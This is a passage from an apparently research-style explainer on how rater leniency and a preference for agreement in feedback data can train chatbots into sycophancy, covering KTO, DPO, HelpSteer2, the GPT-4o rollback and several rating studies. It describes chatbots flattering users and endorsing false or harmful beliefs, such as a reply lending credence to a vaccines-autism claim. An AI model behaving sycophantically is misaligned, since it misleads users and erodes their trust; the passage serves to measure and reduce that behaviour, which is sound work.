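The factor $e^{\beta h(x)}$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. For example, if the starting model is equally likely to give either of two responses, their rewards are 4 and 3, and $\beta$ is 1, the trained model gives the higher-reward response about 73% of the time. Adding 10 to both rewards, making them 14 and 13, doesn't change that percentage.

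Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state both cancellations as lemmas. If two reward functions differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt, they imply the same Bradley-Terry preferences and the same ideal model. (Their formula has $1/\beta$ where Shapira and colleagues have $\beta$, so a large value means a weaker push.)

This suggests an easy precaution for anyone who collects pointwise ratings, which is to have the same raters score all the responses to a given prompt. Their average leniency then adds the same bonus to each response, so it should cancel out when those responses are compared. Different prompts can have different raters.

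The cancellation can fail in practice because the formula assumes that the reward model attributes the bonus to the prompt alone, and an imperfect reward model may not. For example, generous people might rate warm answers to questions about grief while severe people rate dry answers to questions about tax, with one answer per prompt. High scores then go with both the topic and the warmth, and the data can't separate the two. A reward model that credits the warmth will also favor warm answers to tax questions. *CharacterFlywheel* found that models trained on user signals relied too heavily on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation. Partly because of such problems, *CharacterFlywheel* did not train directly against these models and used them only as extra scores when ranking candidate responses.

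In long conversations, the chatbot's early answers become part of the later prompts. If training rewards whole conversations, a chatbot could therefore get more lenient ratings later by putting the user in a good mood at the start.

Comparing scores across prompts also causes problems. Developers often look for difficult prompts by picking those whose responses receive the lowest average reward. *CharacterFlywheel* found that this method selected four times too many role-play and romantic prompts, because longer conversations received systematically lower scores whatever their difficulty. It switched to selecting prompts whose responses varied most in reward. A bonus that depends only on the prompt raises the reward of every response by the same amount, so it doesn't affect this variation.

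### Thumbs labels without a partner

Some training methods use thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels directly, without a second response for comparison. The best known is KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) designed because these labels are cheaper and more plentiful than comparisons.

For each labelled response, KTO calculates how much more likely the response has become since training began:

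$$r_\theta(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

It then compares this number with a reference point. Training pushes the number above the reference point for responses with a thumbs up and below it for responses with a thumbs down. In the standard version, a small batch of examples with different prompts shares one reference point, which measures roughly how far the model as a whole has moved from its starting point. The calculation doesn't adjust for how generous each rater is.

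Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest converting scores above some threshold to thumbs up and those below it to thumbs down. With a threshold of 3.5, the severe rater's 3 for the honest answer becomes a thumbs down and the lenient rater's 4 for the flattering answer becomes a thumbs up, so KTO would train the model towards flattery.

Having each rater score both answers removes the reversal, but converting the scores to thumbs up or down still loses information. The lenient rater's 5 and 4 both become thumbs up, and the severe rater's 3 and 2 both become thumbs down. Each answer gets one thumbs up and one thumbs down, so the labels no longer show that the honest answer is better. Comparing each rater's original scores for the two answers would have preserved the difference.

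Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that, when the reference point stays fixed, a bonus that depends only on the prompt changes the values people are assumed to place on responses, but not the Bradley-Terry preferences or the ideal model. The theorem doesn't show how far leniency would distort a model trained with KTO, and the paper's main experiments test general quality and skills such as mathematics.

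Those experiments give developers good reasons to use KTO. On one dataset, the researchers kept only one response per prompt, which cut the training data by 72%. The resulting model still beat reference answers about 63% of the time, compared with 60% for a model trained by direct preference optimization on all the pairs. The margins of error overlap, but KTO did at least roughly as well with much less data. Unfortunately, leniency is hardest to separate from quality when each prompt has only one response.

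Whether leniency reaches the reward depends as much on where the labels come from as on the training method. In most of their KTO experiments, Ethayarajh and colleagues converted comparisons into thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels by marking the winner as good and the loser as bad. A rater's general leniency cancels out in a comparison because it raises both responses equally, so it was already absent from the labels used for KTO training.

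### A matched test of ratings and comparisons

Ratings and comparisons usually come from different people judging different texts, so it is hard to tell which format is better. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by having the same annotators judge the same responses in both formats. For each prompt, an annotator scored two responses on five-point scales for helpfulness and four other qualities, then chose the better one, said how much better it was and wrote down why. The researchers asked for three to five annotators per prompt.

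They trained reward models on each kind of data and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model must score the better of two responses higher.

| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, counting only who won | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, weighted by how much better the winner was | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 |

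Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little, provided that training uses all the information the annotators gave.

That conclusion doesn't extend to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from the public, because ratings did well in this project under close to ideal conditions. Each annotator rated both responses to a prompt, so a lenient annotator raised both scores by about the same amount and barely changed the difference between them. A little leniency may still have affected that difference when the researchers discarded outlying scores, because the remaining scores for the two responses could come from different people. Otherwise, the design removed the effect of leniency before training began.

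The comparisons also captured differences that the ratings missed. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Turning one person's ratings into comparisons by subtraction removes leniency, but it also loses every preference too small to show up on a five-point scale. When Wang and colleagues replaced the real comparisons with converted ratings in the last row of the table, the score fell from 93.7 to 92.9. A chatbot trained on converted ratings scored 32.6 on AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions, compared with 40.4 for one trained on real comparisons.

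The study provides little evidence about sycophancy, since RewardBench isn't designed to measure it. Wang and colleagues did instruct annotators to prefer a response that challenged a false premise. They also had a language model check the annotators' written reasons for 24 factors, and it found agreement with the user's stated beliefs in only 0.3% of the reasons. They take this low rate as a sign that their guidance worked. The evidence is weak, because an annotator swayed by agreement would probably call the answer helpful, and many prompts may contain no opinion to agree with.

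### Strengths, ties and the top of the scale

When annotators say how much better one answer is than another, their leniency cancels out, but differences in how they use the scale remain. One annotator may say "much better" where another says "slightly better" about the same pair. A simple model gives each annotator a positive multiplier $a_j$, and the reported difference is $a_j(q_A - q_B)$. The multiplier never changes which answer wins, so it has no effect when the developer records only the winner.

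How strongly an annotator tends to state preferences matters when training uses preference strength. The weighted method in the HelpSteer2 experiment counts "much better" three times as heavily as "slightly better", so an annotator with an extreme style can have up to three times the influence of a cautious one. Wang and colleagues reduced this effect by averaging similar annotators. Without averaging, a few emphatic annotators who like agreement could outweigh a larger number of cautious ones who don't.

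Discarding weak preferences has a similar effect. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan et al., 2024) reports that the developers of Meta's Llama 3 collected four levels of preference but trained only on the top two, which they treated as the same. Under that rule, an annotator who never chose a rating stronger than "slightly better" would have no influence.

Liu and colleagues propose keeping every judgment and turning it into a probability, with 0.5 for a tie, 0.75 for "slightly better" and 1 for "better". Their theory assumes that these numbers are correct on average across annotators, even if individuals are wrong. They compare this to a contest in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. The average guess was 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. To help annotators use the scale in the same way, Liu and colleagues suggest telling them that "slightly better" means 75%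 of people would prefer the response.

A shared definition should bring extreme and cautious annotators closer together. But this one risks rewarding sycophancy, because it asks annotators to predict what most people would prefer. If 75% of people prefer a flattering answer to an honest one, an annotator who follows the instruction has to mark the flattering answer as slightly better. Averaging over many people may not correct this, because it removes only the errors they make independently, and they may share a liking for agreement.

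Each rater also has their own threshold for calling two answers a tie, and leniency doesn't affect it. Wang and colleagues didn't let annotators declare a tie between two acceptable answers, because they wanted to discourage noncommittal ratings. But when two answers are equally good, annotators who must choose one need some other basis, and they could easily favor the more flattering answer. The HelpSteer2 guidelines provide a harmless tiebreaker, which is to choose the shorter answer.

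Language models used as judges appear to have this weakness. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested four of them on pairs of responses that followed their formatting instructions equally well. The models gave both responses the same score in 85% to 93% of cases when they scored each one separately, but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases when they compared the two directly, although they had the option.

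In a second experiment, Tripathi and colleagues took pairs that the models had already judged and rewrote the losing response in a more flattering tone. The models switched to the rewritten response in 34.9% of direct comparisons, but in only 9.7% of cases when they scored the responses separately. Human annotators may not behave like these models, but if they do, comparisons would remove leniency while strengthening the preference for agreement, which would make them a poor choice for reducing sycophancy.

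Separate scores can lose information at the top of the scale. Suppose a rater adds 2 to every score and would give our honest answer a 6 and the flattering one a 5. On a five-point scale, both get a 5. Subtracting 2 from each then produces two 3s, so the correction can't recover the difference. In the HelpSteer2 data, the average coherence score was 3.64 out of 4, which means many responses must have been at or near the maximum. The problem is most extreme with thumbs up or down, because that scale has only two points. A severe rater loses information in the same way at the bottom of the scale.

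### What the GPT-4o episode says about thumbs

The GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI withdrew within days, is the best-known case in which a developer linked thumbs data to sycophancy. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It described thumbs as one of the signals OpenAI used to shape its models' behaviour. A second post, on 2 May, treated the update's new thumbs signal as only one possible cause among several changes, which also included better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and of fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it individually.

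Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from the public have most of the features that let leniency into a reward. Different people rate different answers, they choose when to rate, and the scale has two points. But OpenAI's explanation for GPT-4o's sycophancy is that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses", which describes a preference for agreement rather than leniency.

The company's tests before the release support the same conclusion. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product on separate groups of people. In such tests it normally measures thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The results suggested that users liked the new model, and OpenAI released it even though some of its expert testers had said it felt slightly off. None of its checks before release specifically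 measured sycophancy.

If OpenAI assigned users to the two versions at random, as is usual in an A/B test, lenient users would have been about equally common in both groups, and leniency would be unlikely to explain the new model's good results. Users may have liked things about the update other than its flattery, and OpenAI has not published the side-by-side results separately. But if flattery was part of the appeal, replacing thumbs ratings with comparisons would not have prevented the problem.

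## Measure whether raters reward agreement

A preference for agreement affects both ratings and comparisons, so a developer who wants to correct it must first measure it. Most developers already have the main data they need, which is comparisons showing which of two answers people preferred. They also need to label how far each answer agrees with the user and whether the user was right.

### Why the user's claims need labels too

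The basic measure is how often people preferred the more agreeable of two answers. If $S^+$ is the agreement score of the preferred answer and $S^-$ is that of the rejected one, the margin is

$$\text{margin} = P(S^+ > S^-) - P(S^+ < S^-)$$

Pairs with equal scores count as ties. The more agreeable answer has a margin of +10 points if it wins 55% of comparisons and loses 45%, or if it wins 20%, loses 10% and ties the rest.

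A positive margin can arise even if people don't like flattery, because users are often right, and an answer that agrees with a correct claim is usually better than one that disputes it. In the invented example below, four fifths of the users' claims are correct, and every pair contains one answer that agrees with the user and one that disagrees. A careful rater picks the better answer 80% of the time. A second rater is just as careful but adds a bonus of one logit to any answer that agrees.

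| Rater | Margin on valid claims | Margin on invalid claims | Margin overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | +60 | −60 | +36 |
| Careful, but adds one logit for agreement | +83 | −19 | +63 |

The careful rater has no preference for agreement but still has an overall margin of +36 because most users were right. The bias shows up on the invalid claims, where the margin should be strongly negative. The biased rater still prefers the correction more often than not, so their margin there is also negative, but not negative enough. Even a margin near zero on invalid claims is therefore a bad sign.

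Splitting the data also gives a rough estimate of the agreement bonus. Suppose the better answer leads by $d$ logits on quality and agreeing with the user adds $b$. The log-odds that the agreeing answer wins are $d + b$ when the user is right and $-d + b$ when the user is wrong, so their average is $b$. For the biased rater, the log-odds are 2.39 and −0.39, which average to 1. The estimate is rough because the quality gap in real data is rarely the same for correct and incorrect claims.

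### An early estimate from regression

Sharma and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of agreement by holding other qualities constant. They took 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a public dataset of crowdworkers' comparisons that Anthropic collected. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic, more assertive or closer to the user's views. Each feature $\phi_i$ was +1 if response A had more of it, −1 if B did, and 0 if there was no difference. A logistic regression then predicted which response the crowdworker had chosen:

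$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha_1\phi_1 + \alpha_2\phi_2 + \dots + \alpha_{23}\phi_{23})}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model with the difference between the two scores broken down into features. The weight $\alpha_i$ is the number of logits that feature $i$ adds. The model includes all 23 features at once, so the weight for matching the user's views measures the effect of matching them when GPT-4 considered the two responses equally truthful, empathetic and so on. This comes close to isolating a preference for agreement.

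The model correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices in pairs it had not seen. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, reached about 72%, so the 23 features captured most of what was predictable. No single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points (from 50% to 56%, or roughly a quarter of a logit). Matching the user's views was among the most influential features, and it stayed near the top, though not always first, when Sharma and colleagues varied the analysis. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to win.

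The regression did not record whether the user was right, so a response that matched a correct belief counted the same as one that matched a mistake. Controlling for truthfulness helps with factual questions, but much less when a user wants to hear that a poem is good or that a friend was at fault. In a separate experiment with mistaken users, Sharma and colleagues found that people tended to prefer truthful responses but sometimes chose a convincingly written response that confirmed the mistake.

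### Splitting the comparisons by validity

In October 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues published the most detailed measurement so far. They used a language model to label each claim as valid, partly valid, invalid, contested, uncheckable, lacking good evidence (such as "turmeric cures arthritis") or a matter of faith or values.

The middle steps of its seven-step response scale, which include omission and implicit validation, matter because a response can go along with a claim without endorsing it. In one example, a user asks how vaccines cause autism, and a sycophantic reply mentions "various theories" and describes the science as still debated. The reply never says that the user is right, but it leaves a false belief uncorrected and makes it look respectable.

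Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared the grader's labels with human judgments. Three of them labelled 299 responses for inappropriate agreement, then discussed their disagreements and settled their final labels. The grader matched the majority on 275 responses, or 92%. In all 24 mismatches, the grader flagged a response that the majority had accepted, so it is somewhat strict. It also matched 92 of 99 further judgments that a panel of five experts had agreed on.

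The margins depend on the seven-point scale, which these tests support less than the yes-or-no flag. When three language models graded the same pairs, any two agreed only 54% to 61% of the time on which response was more validating, with a tie as a third option. Random grading errors make a real preference look smaller. If a grader reversed the order in one untied pair out of five, a true margin of +10 would appear as +6. All three graders found positive margins in every dataset, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size.

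The team applied the grader to HH-RLHF and two other public datasets, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public vote between two chatbots' responses. In Community Alignment, which its creators designed to study differences in values, annotators in five countries choose among four responses. After dropping conversations in which the user made no claim, the team had 41,783 graded instances. Community Alignment has so many instances because the team split each four-way choice into pairs.

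| Dataset | Pairs | More agreeable response won | Tie in agreement | Less agreeable response won | Margin | Untied pairs won by the more agreeable response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 18,060 | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 12,759 | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 32,891 | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues present their work as a correction to the idea that feedback broadly teaches flattery, while Sharma and colleagues present theirs as support for it. Yet both teams found a modest preference for agreeable responses in HH-RLHF. Without controlling for other features, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the more agreeable response won 59% of untied pairs. Sharma and colleagues controlled for 22 other features and put the figure at no more than about 56%.

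The disagreement is mainly about what the preference means, and for that we need the margins for different kinds of claim.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
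| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Unsupported, about the user's self-image | too few | too few | −7.7 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that if people simply liked agreement, the margin should be positive everywhere, and that the most telling cases would be those in which the user is wrong. Instead, they often found the largest margins where agreement was appropriate, and where it wasn't, the results conflicted across datasets. They conclude that the data weaken the simple account that annotators generally prefer agreement and so teach models to flatter. They propose a narrower mechanism instead, in which the preference depends on the kind of claim, the kind of user and the instructions to annotators.

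The +23.4 figure is the exception that should worry developers most. When Chatbot Arena users made a moral or interpersonal claim that the grader considered invalid, they clearly favoured the response that agreed with it. The exact size of this preference is uncertain because the team reported any slice with more than 100 pairs, and a slice of about 100 would have a margin of error of about 13 points.

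### How reassuring a small margin is

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also compared how often the preferred and rejected responses were flagged for inappropriate agreement. Pairs in which only the preferred response was flagged were slightly more common than pairs in which only the rejected one was, by 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. The researchers take these small gaps as further evidence that raters' preference for agreement is weak where it would do harm.

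The gaps are small partly because the two responses had the same flag in 80% to 87% of pairs, and those pairs can't be used to tell whether raters favor flattery. In the remaining pairs, exactly one response was inappropriately agreeable, and people chose it 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment. Careful raters should usually reject such a response unless it is better in other ways, but these raters chose it at least half the time.

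They were much less tolerant of the opposite mistake. When exactly one response in a pair wrongly challenged a valid claim, raters rejected it 74% of the time in Chatbot Arena, 59% in HH-RLHF and about 61% in Community Alignment. Disliking an unfair correction is reasonable, but if raters penalize unwarranted criticism and tolerate unwarranted agreement, agreeing earns a chatbot better ratings when it is uncertain whether the user is right.

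The responses in a pair also differ in ways unrelated to agreement. In Chatbot Arena, they usually come from two different models, and the more agreeable model may also be more capable. Raters may therefore prefer some agreeable responses because they are better, which would make the preference for agreement itself smaller than the margin.

### What the collection method has to do with it

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that raters were asked to play different roles in the three datasets. Chatbot Arena voters pick whichever response they personally prefer. Anthropic's crowdworkers picked the more helpful response as if they had written the request themselves. Community Alignment annotators may have thought more explicitly about values. Preferences would then depend on the task as well as on the raters and the text.

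This fits the earlier suggestion that people are easier to flatter about their own affairs than about a stranger's. It's hard to confirm from these data, because the datasets differ in much more than their instructions:

- Community Alignment has more conversations about morals and relationships (30%, against 18% in Chatbot Arena and 13% in HH-RLHF), and far more about how users see themselves.
- Its responses resemble each other more. With 70% of pairs tied on agreement, annotators had less flattery to choose or reject.
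- Chatbot Arena has the largest share of users who seem closed to criticism, for example because they are defensive or treat the matter as settled.

That last difference could matter a great deal. On valid claims in Chatbot Arena, the margin was +21.8 for users who seemed closed to criticism and +13.4 for those who invited it. On invalid claims, users who invited criticism had a margin of −3.5, so they slightly preferred the less agreeable response. The preference for agreement therefore varied with both the user and the claim, even within one website.

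Other patterns differ between datasets. When more was at stake for the user, the margin rose from 7.8 to 16.3 in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. Language doesn't explain Community Alignment's low margin, which was only +0.7 even in English-language conversations.

Even Community Alignment is less reassuring in some subsets. Among its US annotators, the more agreeable response won about 60% of untied pairs when a factual claim was invalid and 59% when it was valid, so these annotators apparently favored agreement equally whether or not the user was right. By the averaging rule above, this preference is a bonus of roughly 0.4 logits. The estimate for invalid claims comes from only 375 pairs and has a margin of error of at least seven points. The same group strongly preferred less agreeable responses when users made contested claims about themselves, with a margin of −14.2.

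To isolate the effect of the instructions, a developer could randomly assign raters to two groups and show both the same pairs. One group would rate the responses as if they were the user, and the other would judge from outside whether each response serves the user well. Any difference between the groups' margins on invalid claims would come from the role they were given.

### Experiments that vary the flattery

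Experiments avoid many of these problems because the researcher decides how agreeable the answer is. Cheng and colleagues described two such experiments in a preprint and added a third when their paper appeared in *Science* in March 2026. The three experiments had 2,405 participants in total.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves as the poster in one of four real Reddit disputes. Commenters had decided that the poster was in the wrong, but GPT-4o had taken the poster's side. Some participants read a reply based on GPT-4o's verdict. Others read a reply in roughly the same style that used the commenters' arguments and told the poster they were at fault. This is in effect a test on invalid moral claims. In the other experiment, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed either to justify or to condemn their actions.

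| Experiment | Participants | Extra quality points for the sycophantic answer, on a seven-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with warm or neutral wording | 804 | 0.64 |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply attributed to an AI or a person | 801 | 0.90 |
| Participant's own conflict, in a live chat | 800 | 0.46 |

These differences are about 9% in the first and last experiments and 15% in the middle one. People preferred the flattering answer even when the dispute was imaginary, so the preference doesn't require a personal stake. This matters for annotators, who often have to imagine themselves as the user.

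But the critical chatbot in the live experiment had to treat the user's behaviour as unjustified and morally unacceptable, whatever the user had done. Either side could have had a case in these conflicts, so some participants may have rated the chatbot lower simply because its verdict was unfair. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition.

For *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people hold short conversations with three chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, in random order and without labels. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging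 chatbot were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

In another of their studies, 391 people discussed a personal situation with either the sycophantic or the neutral chatbot and then rated the support they received. The differences are in standard deviations.

| Kind of support | Advantage of the sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|
| Recognition of the user's strengths | 0.73 |
| Understanding and care | 0.54 |
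| Confidence about what to do next | 0.39 |
| Practical advice and new perspectives | 0.07 (not significant) |

The pleasant experience evidently didn't raise users' opinion of the advice by much. If annotators behave the same way, the wording of the rating question could matter a lot. Asking which response they prefer invites them to reward the feeling of being understood, whereas asking them to rate the information in a response may not. This is only an inference from users who separately rated each kind of support, and the chatbot's affirmation may often have been deserved.

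A choice between flattery and neutrality also doesn't show how much flattery people want. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: an ordinary version with no special instructions, one instructed to be mildly sycophantic, one instructed to be strongly sycophantic, and an "objective" version instructed to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the objective version ended up correct on 81.9% of questions, the ordinary version on 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version on 8.7%.

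Two hundred people then each discussed three policy questions, including one about a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. On five-point scales, they rated the objective version 0.7 to 0.8 points lower for respect than the others and about 0.5 to 0.6 points lower for satisfaction. They also trusted it about 0.5 points less than the ordinary version. The two sycophantic versions were rated no higher than the ordinary one. Naveed and Fain note that the ordinary version already agreed with users' stated opinions 72% to 80% of the time in their tests, so extra flattery may have had little room to raise ratings.

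If that's right, the preference for agreement levels off, and people penalise its absence more than they reward an excess. But the levelling off could have other causes, because average satisfaction with the ordinary version was already 4.4 out of 5, which left little room for higher scores, and with about 50 people per version the study could have missed a difference of a quarter of a point. Naveed and Fain also can't tell whether people disliked the disagreement or the way the objective version expressed it. If tone was the problem, developers could improve that version's ratings without making it less accurate.

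### Which raters favour flattery

The hypothesis that generous annotators teach chatbots to flatter needs more than an average preference. It needs lenient or agreeable people to like flattery more than others do. For agreeableness, the personality data from Cheng and colleagues allow a direct test. In simplified form, the model is

$$\text{quality rating} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 F + \beta_2 A + \beta_3 (F \times A)$$

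where $F$ is 1 for a flattering answer and 0 for a critical one, and $A$ is the rater's agreeableness. The coefficient $\beta_2$ captures leniency, since it raises the ratings of flattering and critical answers alike. The coefficient $\beta_3$ captures an extra liking for flattery among agreeable people, which statisticians call moderation.

In the preprint's two experiments, Cheng and colleagues found the mild leniency mentioned earlier, with quality ratings rising by about 0.16 points for each point of agreeableness. More agreeable participants were also more willing to use the chatbot again and trusted its abilities more. They were no more convinced than others that they had been in the right, so their leniency did not extend to their own behavior.

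There was no good evidence of moderation. The *Science* paper, which includes a third experiment, reports the same pattern as the preprint: agreeableness had a significant effect of its own, but no trait significantly changed the effect of flattery on ratings of quality, trust or willingness to return. The two uncorrected results in which flattery worked less well on agreeable people may well be due to chance. The preprint's corrections imply about 260 tests of moderation across all traits and outcomes. Of these, 12 were significant at the usual 5% level, close to the 13 or so expected by chance.

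The experiments make a large effect unlikely, but the test could easily have missed a modest one. When half the participants are in each group, the standard error of $\beta_3$ is about twice that of $\beta_2$, or roughly 0.11 to 0.13 for quality ratings. An extra liking for flattery as large as the leniency effect would usually have gone undetected. The questionnaire also measured five traits with only ten items, and such a crude measure makes any real relationship harder to find.

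Choosing conscientious people as raters is no safer. In the imagined disputes, more conscientious participants preferred the flattering answer slightly more strongly, though this result also disappeared after correction.

Expertise is another plausible protection against flattery, and OpenAI's expert testers did sense that something was off with the GPT-4o update that ordinary users liked. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, offer some indirect evidence. Their software has a language model judge which response in each pair shows more of a given trait, then compares those judgments with people's choices. The result is a "strength" score:

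$$\text{strength} = \kappa \times \text{relevance}$$

Relevance is the share of pairs in which the responses differ on the trait. Cohen's kappa ($\kappa$) measures how far people's choices agree with the trait beyond chance. The software sets chance at 50%, so if people choose the response with more of the trait in a share $p$ of the pairs that differ, $\kappa$ is $p - (1 - p)$. Multiplying $\kappa$ by relevance gives the share of all pairs in which people choose the response with more of the trait minus the share in which they choose the one with less, which is the margin.

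In Chatbot Arena data, Findeis and colleagues found preference strengths of 0.17 for structured formatting, 0.16 for length and 0.11 for factual correctness, equivalent to margins of +17, +16 and +11. The +8.6 margin for agreement is about half the margin for length, though the comparison is approximate because the two teams used different samples and graders.

Findeis and colleagues also analysed MultiPref, a dataset in which experts and non-experts judged the same pairs. Each column for human annotators gives results for two separate sets of annotations.

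| Trait of the response | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 0.30 and 0.32 | 0.37 and 0.37 | 0.38 |
| More structured formatting | 0.22 and 0.23 | 0.25 and 0.26 | 0.29 |
| More formal language | 0.10 and 0.11 | 0.12 and 0.13 | 0.17 |

Experts relied a little less on these surface features than non-experts did, and the language model relied on them most. Perhaps experts also pay less attention to flattery, since they know more. But the differences are small, and someone who isn't swayed by bullet points may still like being told they are right.

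These studies cannot show whether lenient annotators favour flattery. The public datasets contain comparisons, in which a rater's leniency cancels out. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, each person rated a single answer or conversation, so a high score could come from a generous rater or from one who liked that particular answer. Distinguishing the two requires several scores from the same person.

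A developer with pointwise ratings could run the missing test of whether lenient annotators also favour agreement. The developer would measure each annotator's leniency from their scores on questions where the user expresses no opinion. On questions where the user is wrong, the gap between the annotator's scores for agreeing and correcting answers would measure how much they favour agreement. If the two measures were unrelated across annotators, removing the lenient ones would not weaken the preference for agreement.

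## Work out what an agreement preference does in training

When raters prefer agreement, the preference is often only a few percentage points. Whether that matters depends on how it affects training. Shapira and colleagues trace such a preference from raters' choices to the reward model and then to the assistant. They also derive a penalty that would stop training from making the assistant more sycophantic.

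### From raters' choices to the reward

Shapira and colleagues divide the possible responses to a user's false belief into those that agree with the user and those that correct the user. Comparing two responses of the same kind shows only which is the better example of that kind. To learn whether raters favour agreement over correction, we need mixed pairs, which contain one response of each kind.

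For each mixed pair, take the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing response $y_1$ over the correcting response $y_0$. The mixed-pair bias statistic is the average of these log-odds:

$$B(x) = \text{average of } \log \frac{P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_0)}{P(y_0 \text{ preferred to } y_1)}$$

The average gives each response a weight equal to how often the starting model would write it. In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds for a pair equal the difference between the two rewards, so averaging over all mixed pairs gives

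$$B(x) = \bar{r}_{\text{agree}} - \bar{r}_{\text{correct}}$$

A positive statistic means the reward model scores agreement higher than correction on average, and a negative one means the reverse. A rater's general leniency cancels within each pair, so it doesn't affect the statistic.

### From the reward to the assistant

Since training multiplies each response's chance by $e^{\beta r}$, as in the earlier formula, the odds that the assistant agrees with the false belief change as follows:

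$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{average of } e^{\beta r} \text{ over agreeing responses}}{\text{average of } e^{\beta r} \text{ over corrections}}$$

If we assume that all agreeing responses have the same reward and all corrections have the same reward, the fraction simplifies to $e^{\beta B}$.

Suppose raters choose the agreeing response 62% of the time, which gives a reward gap of about 0.5 logits. The starting model agrees with the false belief 20% of the time, so its odds of agreeing are 0.25. With $\beta = 2$, training multiplies those odds by $e^{2 \times 0.5} = e$, or about 2.7. The new odds are 0.68, so the trained model agrees about 40% of the time.

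| Strength of training ($\beta$) | Agreement if raters choose it 62% of the time | Agreement if raters choose it 52.5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 29% | 22% |
| 2 | 40% | 23% |
| 4 | 65% | 27% |
| 8 | 93% | 36% |

The values of $\beta$ are illustrative, but the table shows that training with a large $\beta$ can turn a slight preference into a large change in behaviour. If raters chose agreement in 58% of mixed pairs, the rate for inappropriate agreement in HH-RLHF, the gap would be 0.32 logits, and training with $\beta = 2$ would raise agreement from 20% to about 32%.

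The effect of training also depends on the model's starting agreement rate, $p$. When training is weak, the rate changes by roughly $\beta\, p(1-p)B$. The product $p(1-p)$ is largest at 50% and close to zero when the model nearly always agrees or nearly always disagrees. With the 0.5-logit gap and $\beta = 2$, a model that starts at 50% rises to 73%, while one that starts at 1% reaches only 2.7%. A model with high confidence in its factual answers is therefore fairly resistant to this effect.

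A rater can have an agreement preference even when the statistic is negative. For the two invented raters in the earlier example, the statistic on false claims is −1.39 for the careful rater and −0.39 for the biased one, who adds one logit for agreement. With $\beta = 2$, training on the careful rater's choices would cut agreement from 20% to about 2%, while training on the biased rater's would cut it only to about 10%. Sycophancy falls in both cases, so a developer who checked only for an increase would not notice that the agreement preference had made the reduction smaller.

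### Why a majority for agreement is not enough

The statistic averages log-odds, so a few agreeing responses that raters almost always reject can outweigh many that they prefer by a small margin. Suppose a user wants to stop taking a prescribed medicine. Raters prefer mild agreeing responses to a correction 65% of the time, but prefer reckless ones only 0.1% of the time. If nine tenths of the agreeing responses are mild and the rest are reckless, raters choose agreement in 58.5% of mixed pairs. But the log-odds are +0.62 for the mild responses and −6.91 for the reckless ones, and their weighted average is −0.13. Very weak training would therefore make the assistant agree slightly less often.

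That result holds in this example only while $\beta$ is below about 0.06. With $\beta = 2$, agreement rises from 20% to 44%. By then, training has almost eliminated the reckless responses, so their very low scores no longer matter, and it favours the mild flattery over the correction.

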